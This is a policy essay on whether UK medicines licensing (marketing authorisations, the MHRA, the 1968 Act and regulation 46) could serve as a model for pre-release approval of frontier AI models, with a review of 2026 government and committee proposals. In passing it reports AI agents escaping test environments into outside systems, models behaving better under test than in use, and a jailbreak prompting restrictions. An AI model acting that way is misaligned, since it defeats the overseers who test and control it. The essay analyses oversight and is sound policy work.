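# UK medicines approval as a model for approving frontier AI releases

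## What a marketing authorisation is, and how the UK now oversees AI releases

A marketing authorisation is the licence that the authorities must grant before anyone may sell or supply a medicine in the United Kingdom, apart from listed exemptions. To get one, a company submits a dossier, which is a structured file of evidence on how it makes the product and what the product did in the laboratory and in patients. This requirement is called approval before release, or pre-clearance, and British law has imposed it on new medicines since 1971.

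No UK law requires AI models to be authorised before release. A company can offer a new model to the British public whenever it likes, subject to general law such as data protection. Government scientists may test the model first, but only if the company lets them, and the company can release it whatever they find. In 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision) broke into outside organisations' computers during tests, and ministers and MPs began to ask whether the state needed more control over what reaches the public. Medicines licensing is one of the most detailed British examples of such control, so it is a natural place to look for a design.

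### Who licenses a medicine

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care, does the daily work. Its assessors read the dossier and question the company about it, its inspectors visit factories, and its safety staff collect reports of side effects after launch.

Regulation 6 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* gives the power to grant, renew, vary, suspend and revoke authorisations to "the licensing authority", which means the Secretary of State and Northern Ireland's health minister, acting alone or together. The MHRA acts on their behalf, and in practice they leave individual licences to its staff. Because the power legally belongs to ministers, a minister answers to Parliament for what the agency does.

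A third body, the Commission on Human Medicines (CHM), is an independent committee of experts, mostly doctors and scientists. It advises the MHRA on new kinds of drug and on difficult cases. The MHRA must normally get the CHM's advice before refusing an application. This protects applicants as well as patients, because officials cannot reject a product solely on their own reading of the evidence.

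Suppose a company has a new compound for high blood pressure. It first tests the compound in cells and animals to learn how it works and at what dose it becomes poisonous. The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004 require the MHRA's permission and a favourable opinion from an ethics committee before a trial in people can begin, so the state is involved well before the company seeks to sell the drug. In early trials, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy ones, to find a tolerable dose. Later trials enrol patients. In the largest, researchers may randomly assign thousands of patients to the new tablet or a comparison treatment and record what happens to each group.

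All of this usually takes years, and the company pays for it. The company then assembles the dossier and applies. The assessors check whether the evidence supports the company's claims, whether the factory can make the same tablet every time, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients. If all three hold, the licensing authority grants an authorisation for the product and its specified uses, with stated doses and warnings.

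The authorisation also determines how people may obtain the drug. Regulation 5 divides medicines into those available only on prescription, those that only a pharmacy may sell, and those on general sale. A new blood-pressure drug would almost certainly start as prescription only, so patients would need a doctor to prescribe it.

The company may now sell its tablet, but the National Health Service does not have to buy it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence separately judges whether the tablet is good value for money. The MHRA continues to oversee the tablet after it is licensed. Doctors, patients and the company report adverse reactions, which the Regulations define as responses that are "noxious and unintended", and the licensing authority can change the licence or take it away.

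### Thalidomide and the Medicines Act 1968

In 1958 the Distillers Company began selling thalidomide, a sedative from the West German firm Chemie Grünenthal, in Britain. Distillers promoted it as safe, including for pregnant women, many of whom took it for morning sickness. The company withdrew it at the end of 1961, after doctors in West Germany and Australia linked it to severe limb defects in newborn babies. Estimates of the number of children harmed worldwide start at about 10,000. No law had required Distillers to convince any official that the drug was safe before selling it.

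Ministers first responded with a voluntary scheme, setting up the Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963 under the physician Sir Derrick Dunlop. The committee had no legal powers and relied on a promise from the industry's trade associations that their members would not start trials of a new drug or market it against the committee's advice. Parliament replaced the promise with a statute, the Medicines Act 1968, and compulsory licensing began in September 1971. The Human Medicines Regulations, in force since 14 August 2012, consolidated most of that Act with the rules that had come from European law and now govern marketing authorisations.

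For about seven years, then, Britain checked new drugs before their release without any legal power to enforce those checks. The arrangement for AI models in 2026 is more like that period than the licensing system that followed, though it is weaker than the early drug checks in one respect, discussed below.

### Medicines and medical devices

The MHRA already deals with AI products in hospitals and surgeries, but it does not license them as it licenses drugs. Under regulation 2, a medicinal product is a "substance or combination of substances". A substance can qualify because its seller presents it as preventing or treating disease, or because people may use it to make a diagnosis or to change how the body functions through a pharmacological, immunological or metabolic action. Software is not a substance, so it cannot be a medicine. A program that searches a scan for tumours is a medical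 device, although the contrast dye that the patient receives before the scan is a medicine.

Devices come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which do not use marketing authorisations. Manufacturers must show that their devices meet set requirements. They declare this themselves for the lowest-risk devices, but riskier ones need a certificate from an approved body, an independent organisation that the MHRA designates to check manufacturers' evidence. The MHRA keeps a register of devices and can act against unsafe ones, but it does not normally assess and license each device before sale.

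Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker intends for it. A general-purpose chatbot whose developer claims no medical use for it will usually fall outside the device rules, even if many users ask it about their symptoms. The most capable AI models therefore mostly fall outside both regimes, and the existing regulation of AI in healthcare includes no licence that could simply be extended to them.

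### Frontier models and the AI Security Institute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which appeared in autumn 2026. People who test these models distinguish between what a model can do and what its developer has done to keep it from causing harm.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or help a person do, including harmful tasks. Testers might give the model a replica of a company's network and see whether it can break in, or find out how far it can help a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a capable model can cause, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and limiting who gets access. Safeguards that test well do not remove the capability, so someone who gets round the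 filters, or has a copy of the model without them, can still use it.

In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that Rishi Sunak set up as Prime Minister in 2023, does this testing. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to the Commons by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026). The October 2026 budget included an extra £120 million for the institute, according to the Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI examines many of the most powerful models before their public release. Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 that this access was "really, really unique" and that only the United States had anything comparable, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October, after an interruption in its access to American models, the institute was testing again, and Infosecurity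 Magazine named Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models.

AISI does this work by agreement with developers. It cannot demand access to a model or delay or stop a launch. A committee of MPs described the consequences in a November 2026 report, summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The committee listed ten critical weaknesses, including the lack of statutory access to models and of power to halt unsafe deployment, and proposed a separate regulator to fill such gaps.

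AISI's testing constrains AI developers less than Dunlop's committee constrained drug companies in the 1960s. Those companies had promised to hold a product back if the committee advised against it, whereas AISI's testing produces no verdict that developers have agreed to follow. Its findings may persuade a company to fix a safeguard before launch, which is useful, but the company still decides whether to launch.

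### The government's position at the end of 2026

Ministers have declined to rule out compulsory testing. The August interview followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had escaped test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Narayan said that if regulation came to seem the right tool, "of course, we will look at it". ITPro took this to include a requirement to test models before deployment. Narayan also said he did not want to obsess over the mechanism at the expense of public safety. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

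His speech at Imperial College London on 12 October went further in tone. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported his message to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Narayan could only ask companies to follow this rule, which a medicines regulator could enforce, and he left each company to decide whether its control was adequate. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the day's announcements.

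A week later, on 19 October, the government put one proposal into legal form by tabling an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's purpose is to learn how AI-related cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats, and the detail will follow in secondary legislation after consultation.

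Commentators disagree about how much power the clause confers. Miller, in *Cyber security*, reads it narrowly, as letting the government gather information once a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident, while leaving the reporting of near misses voluntary at best. Miller reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. In her view, the Bill could cover a developer indirectly, as a critical supplier, if an energy company or a data centre uses its model.

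Telecompaper's description fits Miller's reading better, but Smith's concern has some basis, because the clause leaves its detail to secondary legislation, which may widen its scope. The disagreement matters less for approval before release than it seems. Miller describes a power triggered by an incident, and Smith describes one triggered by a model's use in an essential service. Neither describes a rule that would keep a new model from the public until an official had approved it.

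The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, discussed AI oversight on 30 November with the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions him on policy. He quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute (2026) warned him, while stressing its own uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he set out four principles for international agreement: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. The independent checks are closest to what a medicines regulator does, and Burnham suggested that the experts doing them might work inside the companies.

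He did not make them compulsory. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he was "offering" AISI's expertise to companies for independent evaluation, and he hoped to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The only legislation in the announcement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not yet passed. Later that week Narayan said he was "incredibly worried" about the possibility of human extinction. In the interview reported in LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, he proposed building the technology in Britain as the long-term remedy.

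As of early December 2026, the government had a capable testing body, a minister who told companies not to release what they could not control, and no announced plan for a licence. If it wanted one, medicines law could supply a working example, with half a century of practice in deciding what evidence to demand and what to do when a product goes wrong after approval. But that practice developed around products such as tablets, which have a fixed composition and act on the body of the person who takes them, where a trial can measure the effect. A frontier model can injure people who have never used it, through what it does as an agent or helps a user to do, and its developer can change it after release. Which parts of medicines approval could work for AI models, and which depend on features that only medicines have?

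## Deciding whether approval before release suits the risk

Approval before release is only one way of controlling a dangerous product. Parliament could instead make developers pay for the harm their models cause, set safety standards and punish breaches, or require companies to publish their test results. Drug companies face versions of all these as well as licensing, so Parliament could combine them for AI too. Licensing also keeps a product off the market while nobody yet knows whether it is safe.

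*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), whose title refers to the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines, defines approval regulation by two powers. The regulator can make a company test its product, and it uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, made developers report certain test results to the government, but it was not approval regulation under this definition because it gave officials no power to block a release.

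The case for applying both powers to frontier models starts with the burden of proof. Normally, an official who wants a product withdrawn must show that something is wrong with it. Under approval, the company must show that the product is acceptable before it can be released. This suits a product whose maker knows far more about it than anyone else. An AI developer has the model before outsiders do and employs the people who trained it.

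Approval also produces evidence that might not otherwise exist. A regulator usually wants more proof than a company would gather for itself, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, so the company runs more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Most of the system's cost comes from those experiments, and little from the agency's decision. Drug companies also earn more from their newest products than from old ones, so even a rich company wants to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge its next drug. AI developers, which release new models every few months, would have a similar incentive.

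Approval comes before anyone is hurt, which matters most when the damage is permanent. A drug company can recall a bad batch of tablets from pharmacies. But according to the Society for Computers & Law, MPs on the Commons business committee heard that developers cannot reliably recall some AI models once people have copied and distributed them widely.

Two research organisations have made this case at length, both drawing on the American regulator, the FDA. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, took its lessons mainly from the FDA's treatment of medical devices. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) emphasised that the FDA's control over entry to the market leads companies to produce evidence about their products that they would otherwise have little reason to collect. The FDA itself approves the riskiest devices before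 sale, but the MHRA does not normally do so, so the closest British equivalent to the procedure Stein and Dunlop admired is the marketing authorisation for medicines.

### What has to be true for approval to work

Carpenter and Ezell ask what an industry must be like for approval to work at all, but take no position on whether it is the best policy, even for drugs. Officials need to know what the product is and who makes it. They need tests that can detect and measure its risks, and they need to see that companies carry out those tests. It must also be hard to develop and sell the product in secret.

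Drugs largely meet these conditions, partly because other institutions help. Companies must disclose a molecule to patent it. American insurers pay for treatment from recognised providers who prescribe from approved lists, so it is difficult to build a large business on an unapproved drug. Doctors, hospitals and research funders keep records that a regulator can use. Frontier AI had few such supports in 2024, and Carpenter and Ezell found it a weak fit on almost every condition. They wrote that approval could still be possible, because policy or changes in the industry could create the missing conditions.

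### A product that keeps changing

A frontier model is harder to define than a molecule. There is no agreed measure of which models are risky enough to regulate, and critics have called the existing legal definitions both too broad and too narrow. After release, a developer or customer can also fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) or put it inside scaffolding (software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks). Either change can make the model more dangerous, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs its own approval.

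Carpenter and Ezell add that this variety makes evidence harder to combine. Doctors' reports on thousands of patients taking the same molecule can be added together, but reports on thousands of differently modified AI systems may reveal little about any one of them. Responsibility is also divided, because a business that builds a service on someone else's model may choose its own filters and monitoring without knowing enough about the model to test it properly.

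The best reply is that the law helps to define the unit in medicine too. As Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, categories such as the "new molecular entity" are partly legal inventions, and medicines law has its own borderline cases. A statute could define the licensed product as a particular version of a model with a stated set of safeguards, and require a new decision when either changes significantly. The business committee has similarly proposed that material changes in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use should trigger reassessment.

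Approval modelled on the UK medicines system would work reasonably well for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer controls the model and can monitor how customers use it. It would work badly for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numerical parameters so that anyone can download and alter them. A regulator could not realistically assess every altered copy, so before the first release it would have to judge both how the model behaves as released and what other people could turn it into.

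### Harms that nobody has thought of

Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk is perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug assessors know many of the things that can go wrong. For example, they know that drugs often damage the liver, how to measure the damage, and how often it leads to a transplant or death. They can then use trials with many patients to estimate the risk.

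AI testers often have no sound basis for estimating the probability of a harm, even when they can describe it. Other harms may not have occurred to anyone. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. Both tend to cover scenarios that people have already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave better during a test than it does in use.

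One answer is that this uncertainty is as much a reason for requiring approval as a reason against it. If companies may release models freely, the public bears a risk that nobody can measure. Under approval, the developer has to wait and pay for testing instead. The regulator could also require evidence on a published list of dangers without claiming that the list is complete.

Such a list would be easier to write now than in 2024. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith told MPs that cyber attacks were the most immediate area of risk and that the company's Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. He also said models might help people create biological or chemical weapons. A regulator could ask for specific tests of both abilities.

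Drug regulation also began without a complete list of harms. In the 1950s companies did not routinely test whether sedatives would damage a foetus, and thalidomide showed that such tests were needed. American law developed gradually, as Carpenter and Ezell recount. A 1906 act allowed the federal government to remove drugs from sale, but the law required review before sale only from the 1930s and proof of effectiveness only from 1962. Testing methods improved over the same period.

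Approval against a list, however, would show only that a model had passed certain tests, and many people would take it to mean that the model was safe. A regulator that tried to avoid this by considering every imaginable disaster would risk being too strict. Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine a terrible outcome does not by itself justify the strictest response. The law would have to specify how much remaining doubt was acceptable, because even a good set of tests cannot settle that question.

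### Harm to people who never use the product

A patient who takes a medicine usually gets the benefit and bears most of the risk, so an assessor can judge whether the benefit outweighs the risk for that kind of patient. With a frontier model, a company may save money by using an AI agent while the harm falls on a hospital whose network the agent attacks. The regulator therefore can't weigh the benefit against the risk for a single user.

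These risks also cross borders. Carpenter and Ezell describe the possible harm from AI as "highly diffusive and contagious", and conclude that countries need common rules for AI far more than they do for drugs. If the MHRA refuses a medicine, few patients in Britain will take it, whatever other countries decide, but a criminal abroad could still target a British company with an AI model that a British regulator had refused.

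But risk to outsiders is also a strong reason for control before release. The hospital did not agree to the risk and got nothing in return, and it may never find out whom to sue. Medicines regulation has some experience of risks that spread between people. Carpenter and Ezell write that the first American products to face something like approval before sale were vaccines, under a 1902 law, and that specialists now know many of the warning signs of infectious risks from biological products.

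Carpenter and Ezell also offer some reassurance about international competition. European countries long had weaker drug approval than the United States, but they moved towards the stricter American system, and the United States did not relax its rules to match. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because a country with strict drug rules could protect its own patients before others followed. British approval of AI would protect much better against harm from services offered in Britain than against attackers who use models hosted elsewhere.

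### Finding out what developers are doing

The other major obstacle, in Carpenter and Ezell's view, is enforcement. Even the FDA struggles with parts of it. One study they cite found that companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 but had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments five years later. Close oversight can also require many staff. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI developers disclose much less than banks do, and some do not fully document their own tests.

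Training the most powerful AI models takes so much computing power that only a few developers can afford it, and the companies that supply the data centres may be able to detect it. A few large companies are easier to supervise than many small ones. That advantage could shrink if cheaper methods allow smaller developers to catch up, or if developers move to countries with weaker rules.

Some AI companies now want more regulation. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reported that OpenAI has called for compulsory national rules that include independent assessments. It also noted that rich companies can absorb the cost of testing more easily than smaller rivals. This is a problem for approval, which is easier to run in an industry with few companies but may help keep the number small.

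Release may also be too late to intervene. An abandoned drug usually harms no one, but someone might steal an unreleased model and use it. In 2026 AI agents reached the systems of outside organisations during tests, which a rule about public release would not cover. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for certain changes to a model. Medicines law has an earlier checkpoint, the permission to begin trials in people, which a scheme that copied only the marketing authorisation would leave out.

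Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval might become workable after a period of lighter regulation. If developers first had to register their models and report tests and incidents, officials could learn how to define a model and which tests predict trouble. Researchers could meanwhile agree on standard methods. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe might happen during this period. That risk is a good reason to require approval earlier for a powerful open-weight model, whose release nobody can reverse. The argument for waiting is stronger for a model that its developer can restrict or switch off.

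### What the two parliamentary committees proposed

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that no bill had appeared more than two years later. In autumn 2026, two parliamentary committees called for such a bill. Both wanted a regulator that could keep a dangerous system off the market, but neither proposed requiring approval for every AI model.

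The first proposal is in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. Its examples included software that profiles prisoners and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action. It recommended a bill that would sort AI systems by risk, with light duties for uses such as shopping or planning social events.

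Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* describes a scheme under which systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. A new independent body would run the scheme. It could also test systems, forbid a launch and order a product's withdrawal if it found unacceptable risks.

The committee separately recommended that developers of powerful models be required to submit new models to the AI Security Institute for review and testing, and that the institute be given a legal footing. As Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes it, this duty to submit a model for examination is different from a duty to wait for a licence. The committee also wanted to prohibit the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, including systems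 that could escape human control. Its chair, Alex Sobel, has introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but it has no government backing and is unlikely to progress, according to Mondaq.

Under these recommendations, an ordinary frontier model would have to go to AISI for testing, but it is unclear whether it would also need approval. That would depend on whether the law classed general-purpose models as high risk in themselves or applied that label only to particular uses, such as recruitment or policing. A bill could define high risk either way, and for frontier models this would be the most important definition in the scheme.

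The comparison with medicines came from TechRadar, which remarked that society does not usually let pharmaceutical companies decide privately whether they have tested their drugs enough. The committee did not present its plan as a version of medicines licensing, and neither the summary of its report nor the press notice reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* mentions medicines. According to Rijo, the committee suggested the EU's AI Act as a starting point for its proposed duties of care on developers and users.

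The Commons business committee's November report, *Guardrails for Growth*, dealt more directly with frontier AI and recommended a bill in the next parliamentary session. Its proposed regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks could not be controlled. SCL's summary of the report contains no comparison with medicines.

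The committee would give the regulator the power to stop a release, which is different from requiring permission for every release. Suppose a developer finishes a model while the regulator is short of staff and has not reached a decision. Under rules like those for medicines, the developer would have to wait, but with only a power to prohibit, it could release the model unless the regulator acted in time, so the public would bear the risk of the regulator's delay. The regulator may also have to justify intervening, whereas a licensing authority can ask the company for more evidence.

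The committee would narrow this difference for some systems. It criticised the lack of compulsory, independently scrutinised safety assessments before high-risk systems are deployed, and wanted developers of "designated" high-risk systems to substantiate their safety claims. A bill that barred deployment until an assessment was complete would have much of the effect of licensing. It would still need to specify whether completing the assessment was enough or the regulator also had to approve the result.

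The two committees also divided the work differently. Like the MHRA, the Joint Committee's new body would assess products and decide whether to approve them, although AISI would examine the powerful models. The business committee wanted ministers to decide what risks society should accept, AISI to supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the rules. Developers might speak more openly to AISI's scientists if those scientists could not block a launch, but the regulator would need enough expertise of its own to question AISI's evidence.

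Developers can cite releases they chose to stop. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told the business committee that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC. This shows that a company can hold back a valuable product, but OpenAI itself set the standard that the model failed.

The government has accepted neither plan. Its deadline for answering the Joint Committee has passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

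### Pre-release review in the United States

The United States moved closer to approving AI models before release in 2026, though it passed no licensing law. In early May the New York Times reported that President Trump was considering a government veto over new AI models. Kevin Hassett, one of his economic advisers, compared the idea to FDA drug approval. Critics of the FDA used the same comparison to argue against it. In *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, Ross Marchand argued that cautious officials would delay useful AI as they had delayed useful medicines.

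In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary evaluation process for frontier AI. The order states that it should not be read as a system of licensing or pre-release vetting. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that it became one in practice. He opposes FDA-style approval for AI.

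His main example is Anthropic's Claude Fable. The company says it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using them. Anthropic said it could not enforce the rule and had to shut the models down altogether.

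The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, that another company had reported. According to Londoño, officials relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Fable returned after several weeks and private negotiations. Its tighter safeguards passed more requests to weaker models. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

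Londoño complains that nobody outside these talks knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough, and he calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Companies had not expected the government to use export controls like this, and they had no obvious way to challenge the decision.

### The risk of political misuse

Londoño also objects to formal approval because an official who can withhold permission can punish a company the government dislikes. He believes the FDA has sometimes imposed extra reviews for political reasons, and he thinks the danger is greater with AI because people use it to write and express opinions. A government might call a model unsafe when it really objected to the model's political output. He also expects large companies to gain influence over the agency that regulates them.

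These are serious objections, but Londoño's own account suggests a partial answer. He accepts that the FDA follows an established process and must base its decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks. A system created by Congress would also require public reasons for decisions and let companies appeal. The White House's informal process had almost none of these protections, so he considers it worse in some respects than an FDA for AI.

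If a regulator published its tests and pass marks in advance, a company could check its model before applying. Anthropic had no such standard to point to during the Fable dispute. If the regulator also had to publish its reasons for refusing a model, outsiders could see whether it had treated two similar models differently, and a court could examine those reasons. A committee of independent experts, like the Commission on Human Medicines, would also make it harder for a minister to invent a technical reason for a political decision.

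Even with publication, a government could favour its friends by writing criteria that suit them and then applying those criteria consistently. Some tests would also have to stay secret, because the details of a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to pass. Independent experts with security clearance could check these tests, but the public would have to trust their judgement. A licensing law also would not stop a government from using other powers, such as export controls, against a company that had already received approval.

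The Fable dispute also weakens the case for having no approval law. The White House had said it was not creating a licensing system, but when a particular model worried it, it found another way to restrict that model. A British government that feared an imminent release might also look for other means, such as private pressure on the company, which Parliament would find harder to examine than a formal refusal. The business committee argued that firms, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. A British AI law that left the final power with ministers, as medicines law does, would need to say when a minister could overrule the regulator's experts and require the minister to publish the reasons.

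## Writing the ban: the product, the act and the exemptions

A law that keeps unapproved products off the market has to define the product, list the forbidden acts and specify who is exempt. For medicines, the ban is in regulation 46 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, and the definition and most of the exemptions are in other provisions.

### What regulation 46 forbids

Nobody may sell or supply an unauthorised medicine, or offer to do so. A company can't avoid the ban by giving the medicine away, because it covers supply as well as sale. The ban also covers offers, so the authorities can act before anyone has bought anything.

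A company that has a licence must also keep to its terms. If the authorisation covers a 10-milligram tablet, the company can't use it to sell a 50-milligram one.

The regulation also covers people further back in the supply chain. It forbids anyone to possess an unauthorised medicine if they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that someone intends to sell or supply it to another person in the UK or the European Economic Area. A patient who keeps unauthorised tablets for personal use does not break this rule, but a warehouse owner who stores thousands of them for a dealer may. Similar wording covers people who manufacture or package a medicine, or arrange for others to make or sell it, when they have reason to believe the sale is unlawful.

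A medicine is unauthorised if it has neither a UK marketing authorisation nor one of a few alternatives, such as the registrations for homoeopathic and traditional herbal products. An EU marketing authorisation also used to count, because Northern Ireland followed EU licensing rules after Brexit. Arnold & Porter's *New Year, New UK-Wide Licensing Regime* (2025) explains that following EU rules complicated supply from Great Britain, the source of almost all of Northern Ireland's medicines. *The Human Medicines (Amendments relating to the Windsor Framework) Regulations 2024* (2024) removed EU authorisations from regulation 46 on 1 January 2025.

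Under regulation 47, anyone who breaches the ban commits an offence. The maximum penalty, after conviction in the higher criminal courts, is two years in prison, a fine or both. A licence holder has a defence if a contractor made the product wrongly, provided the holder had told the contractor the terms of the licence and could not have discovered the breach with reasonable care.

### What counts as a medicine

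Under regulation 2, a substance can be a medicine because of how its seller presents it or because of its function. The presentation test covers sugar pills sold as a cancer treatment, even though they do nothing. Under the function test, a seller cannot escape the law by leaving health claims off the label.

Some products, such as strong vitamins and skin creams, fall near the boundary between medicines and other goods. Part 9 of the Regulations provides a procedure for deciding whether a product on sale without authorisation is a medicine, as Stevens & Bolton's *Life sciences A to Z* (2023) explains. The authorities first make a provisional determination, which the seller can challenge in writing or at a hearing before the final one.

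### Indications and off-label prescribing

An authorisation covers particular uses of a medicine, called indications. Each names a condition and often a group of patients, such as adults with high blood pressure. The licensing authority approves the summary of product characteristics, a document for doctors that lists the medicine's indications, doses and known side effects, and says who should not take it. The label and the leaflet in the box must be consistent with this summary.

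This links the licence to the evidence. If the company tested its drug only in adults with high blood pressure, it will normally get a licence only for them. The company is not allowed to advertise the drug for migraine, even if doctors tell the company it works.

A doctor may still prescribe the drug for migraine. This practice, called off-label prescribing, is lawful because the licence restricts how the company markets the drug but leaves doctors free to use their clinical judgement to prescribe it for other uses. It is common in children's medicine because companies have tested many drugs only in adults. In 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected a challenge by Bayer and Novartis to a policy under which NHS bodies in north-east England offered bevacizumab, a cancer drug, to patients with an eye disease.

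Doctors are responsible for these decisions. The General Medical Council, which registers doctors, expects them to have enough evidence or experience to justify the choice, to oversee the patient's care and to keep a clear record. A doctor who prescribes recklessly can lose the right to practise.

### The exemptions for medicines

A company has to give its product to people before it can gather the evidence for a licence. Regulation 46 therefore allows the supply of unauthorised medicines for clinical trials that meet the conditions in separate legislation.

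*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) rewrote much of that legislation from 28 April 2026. At least five members of an ethics committee must attend the meeting that considers a trial, including a lay member with no background in healthcare or clinical research. The new rules also define a class of lower-risk "notifiable" trials. A trial may qualify if, for instance, the researchers will use a UK-licensed medicine as licensed, or if the authorities in the EU or the United States have approved the trial. First-in-human trials and trials that involve children never qualify.

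Another exemption allows suppliers to provide an unlicensed medicine, known as a "special", for an individual patient. *Unlicensed medicines* (Griffith, 2019) describes patients who cannot take a medicine in its licensed form. A child who cannot swallow tablets may need a liquid version that no company sells. Under regulation 167 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, the maker must follow the specification of a prescriber directly responsible for the patient. The order must be unsolicited, and nobody may advertise the product. The seller must keep records for five years and report suspected serious adverse reactions.

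Doctors and dentists may also make medicines for their own patients, but not on a large scale or by an industrial process. In an emergency, such as the spread of a dangerous infection, the licensing authority can temporarily allow the supply of an unlicensed medicine.

The conditions stop companies from using these exemptions to market unlicensed medicines in the ordinary way. For example, if a manufacturer could advertise specials and wait for orders, it could avoid licensing.

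### Which AI models would need approval

An AI law could borrow both parts of the medicines definition. A test of function would cover any model that could do certain dangerous things, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help. A test of presentation would cover any model advertised by its developer as able to do them.

Nobody knows whether a new model meets the function test until someone has run the right capability evaluations, so a developer could avoid the law by not running them. The presentation test does not solve this problem, because the developer could claim less in its advertising.

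Lawmakers could add a threshold based on something developers almost certainly know, such as the computing power used to train the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Such a threshold is easy to apply but goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power.

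A workable definition would probably require developers to apply for approval of any model above a computing threshold. The regulator could extend that requirement to smaller models with dangerous capabilities through a procedure like the one for borderline medicines. It would issue a provisional determination, hear the developer's objections and then decide.

### Three possible units of approval

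People use the same general-purpose model to write wedding speeches, check contracts and search code for security flaws, so a regulator cannot judge it against one intended use, the way it judges a medicine against its indication. The law must therefore specify what the regulator is approving, and there are three main candidates.

A model's weights, its numerical parameters, are the closest thing to a drug's molecule. A regulator could identify the approved file by a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. But the same weights can be fairly safe behind strict filters and dangerous without them. If the regulator assessed the weights alone, it might refuse a model that the developer could offer safely as a controlled service.

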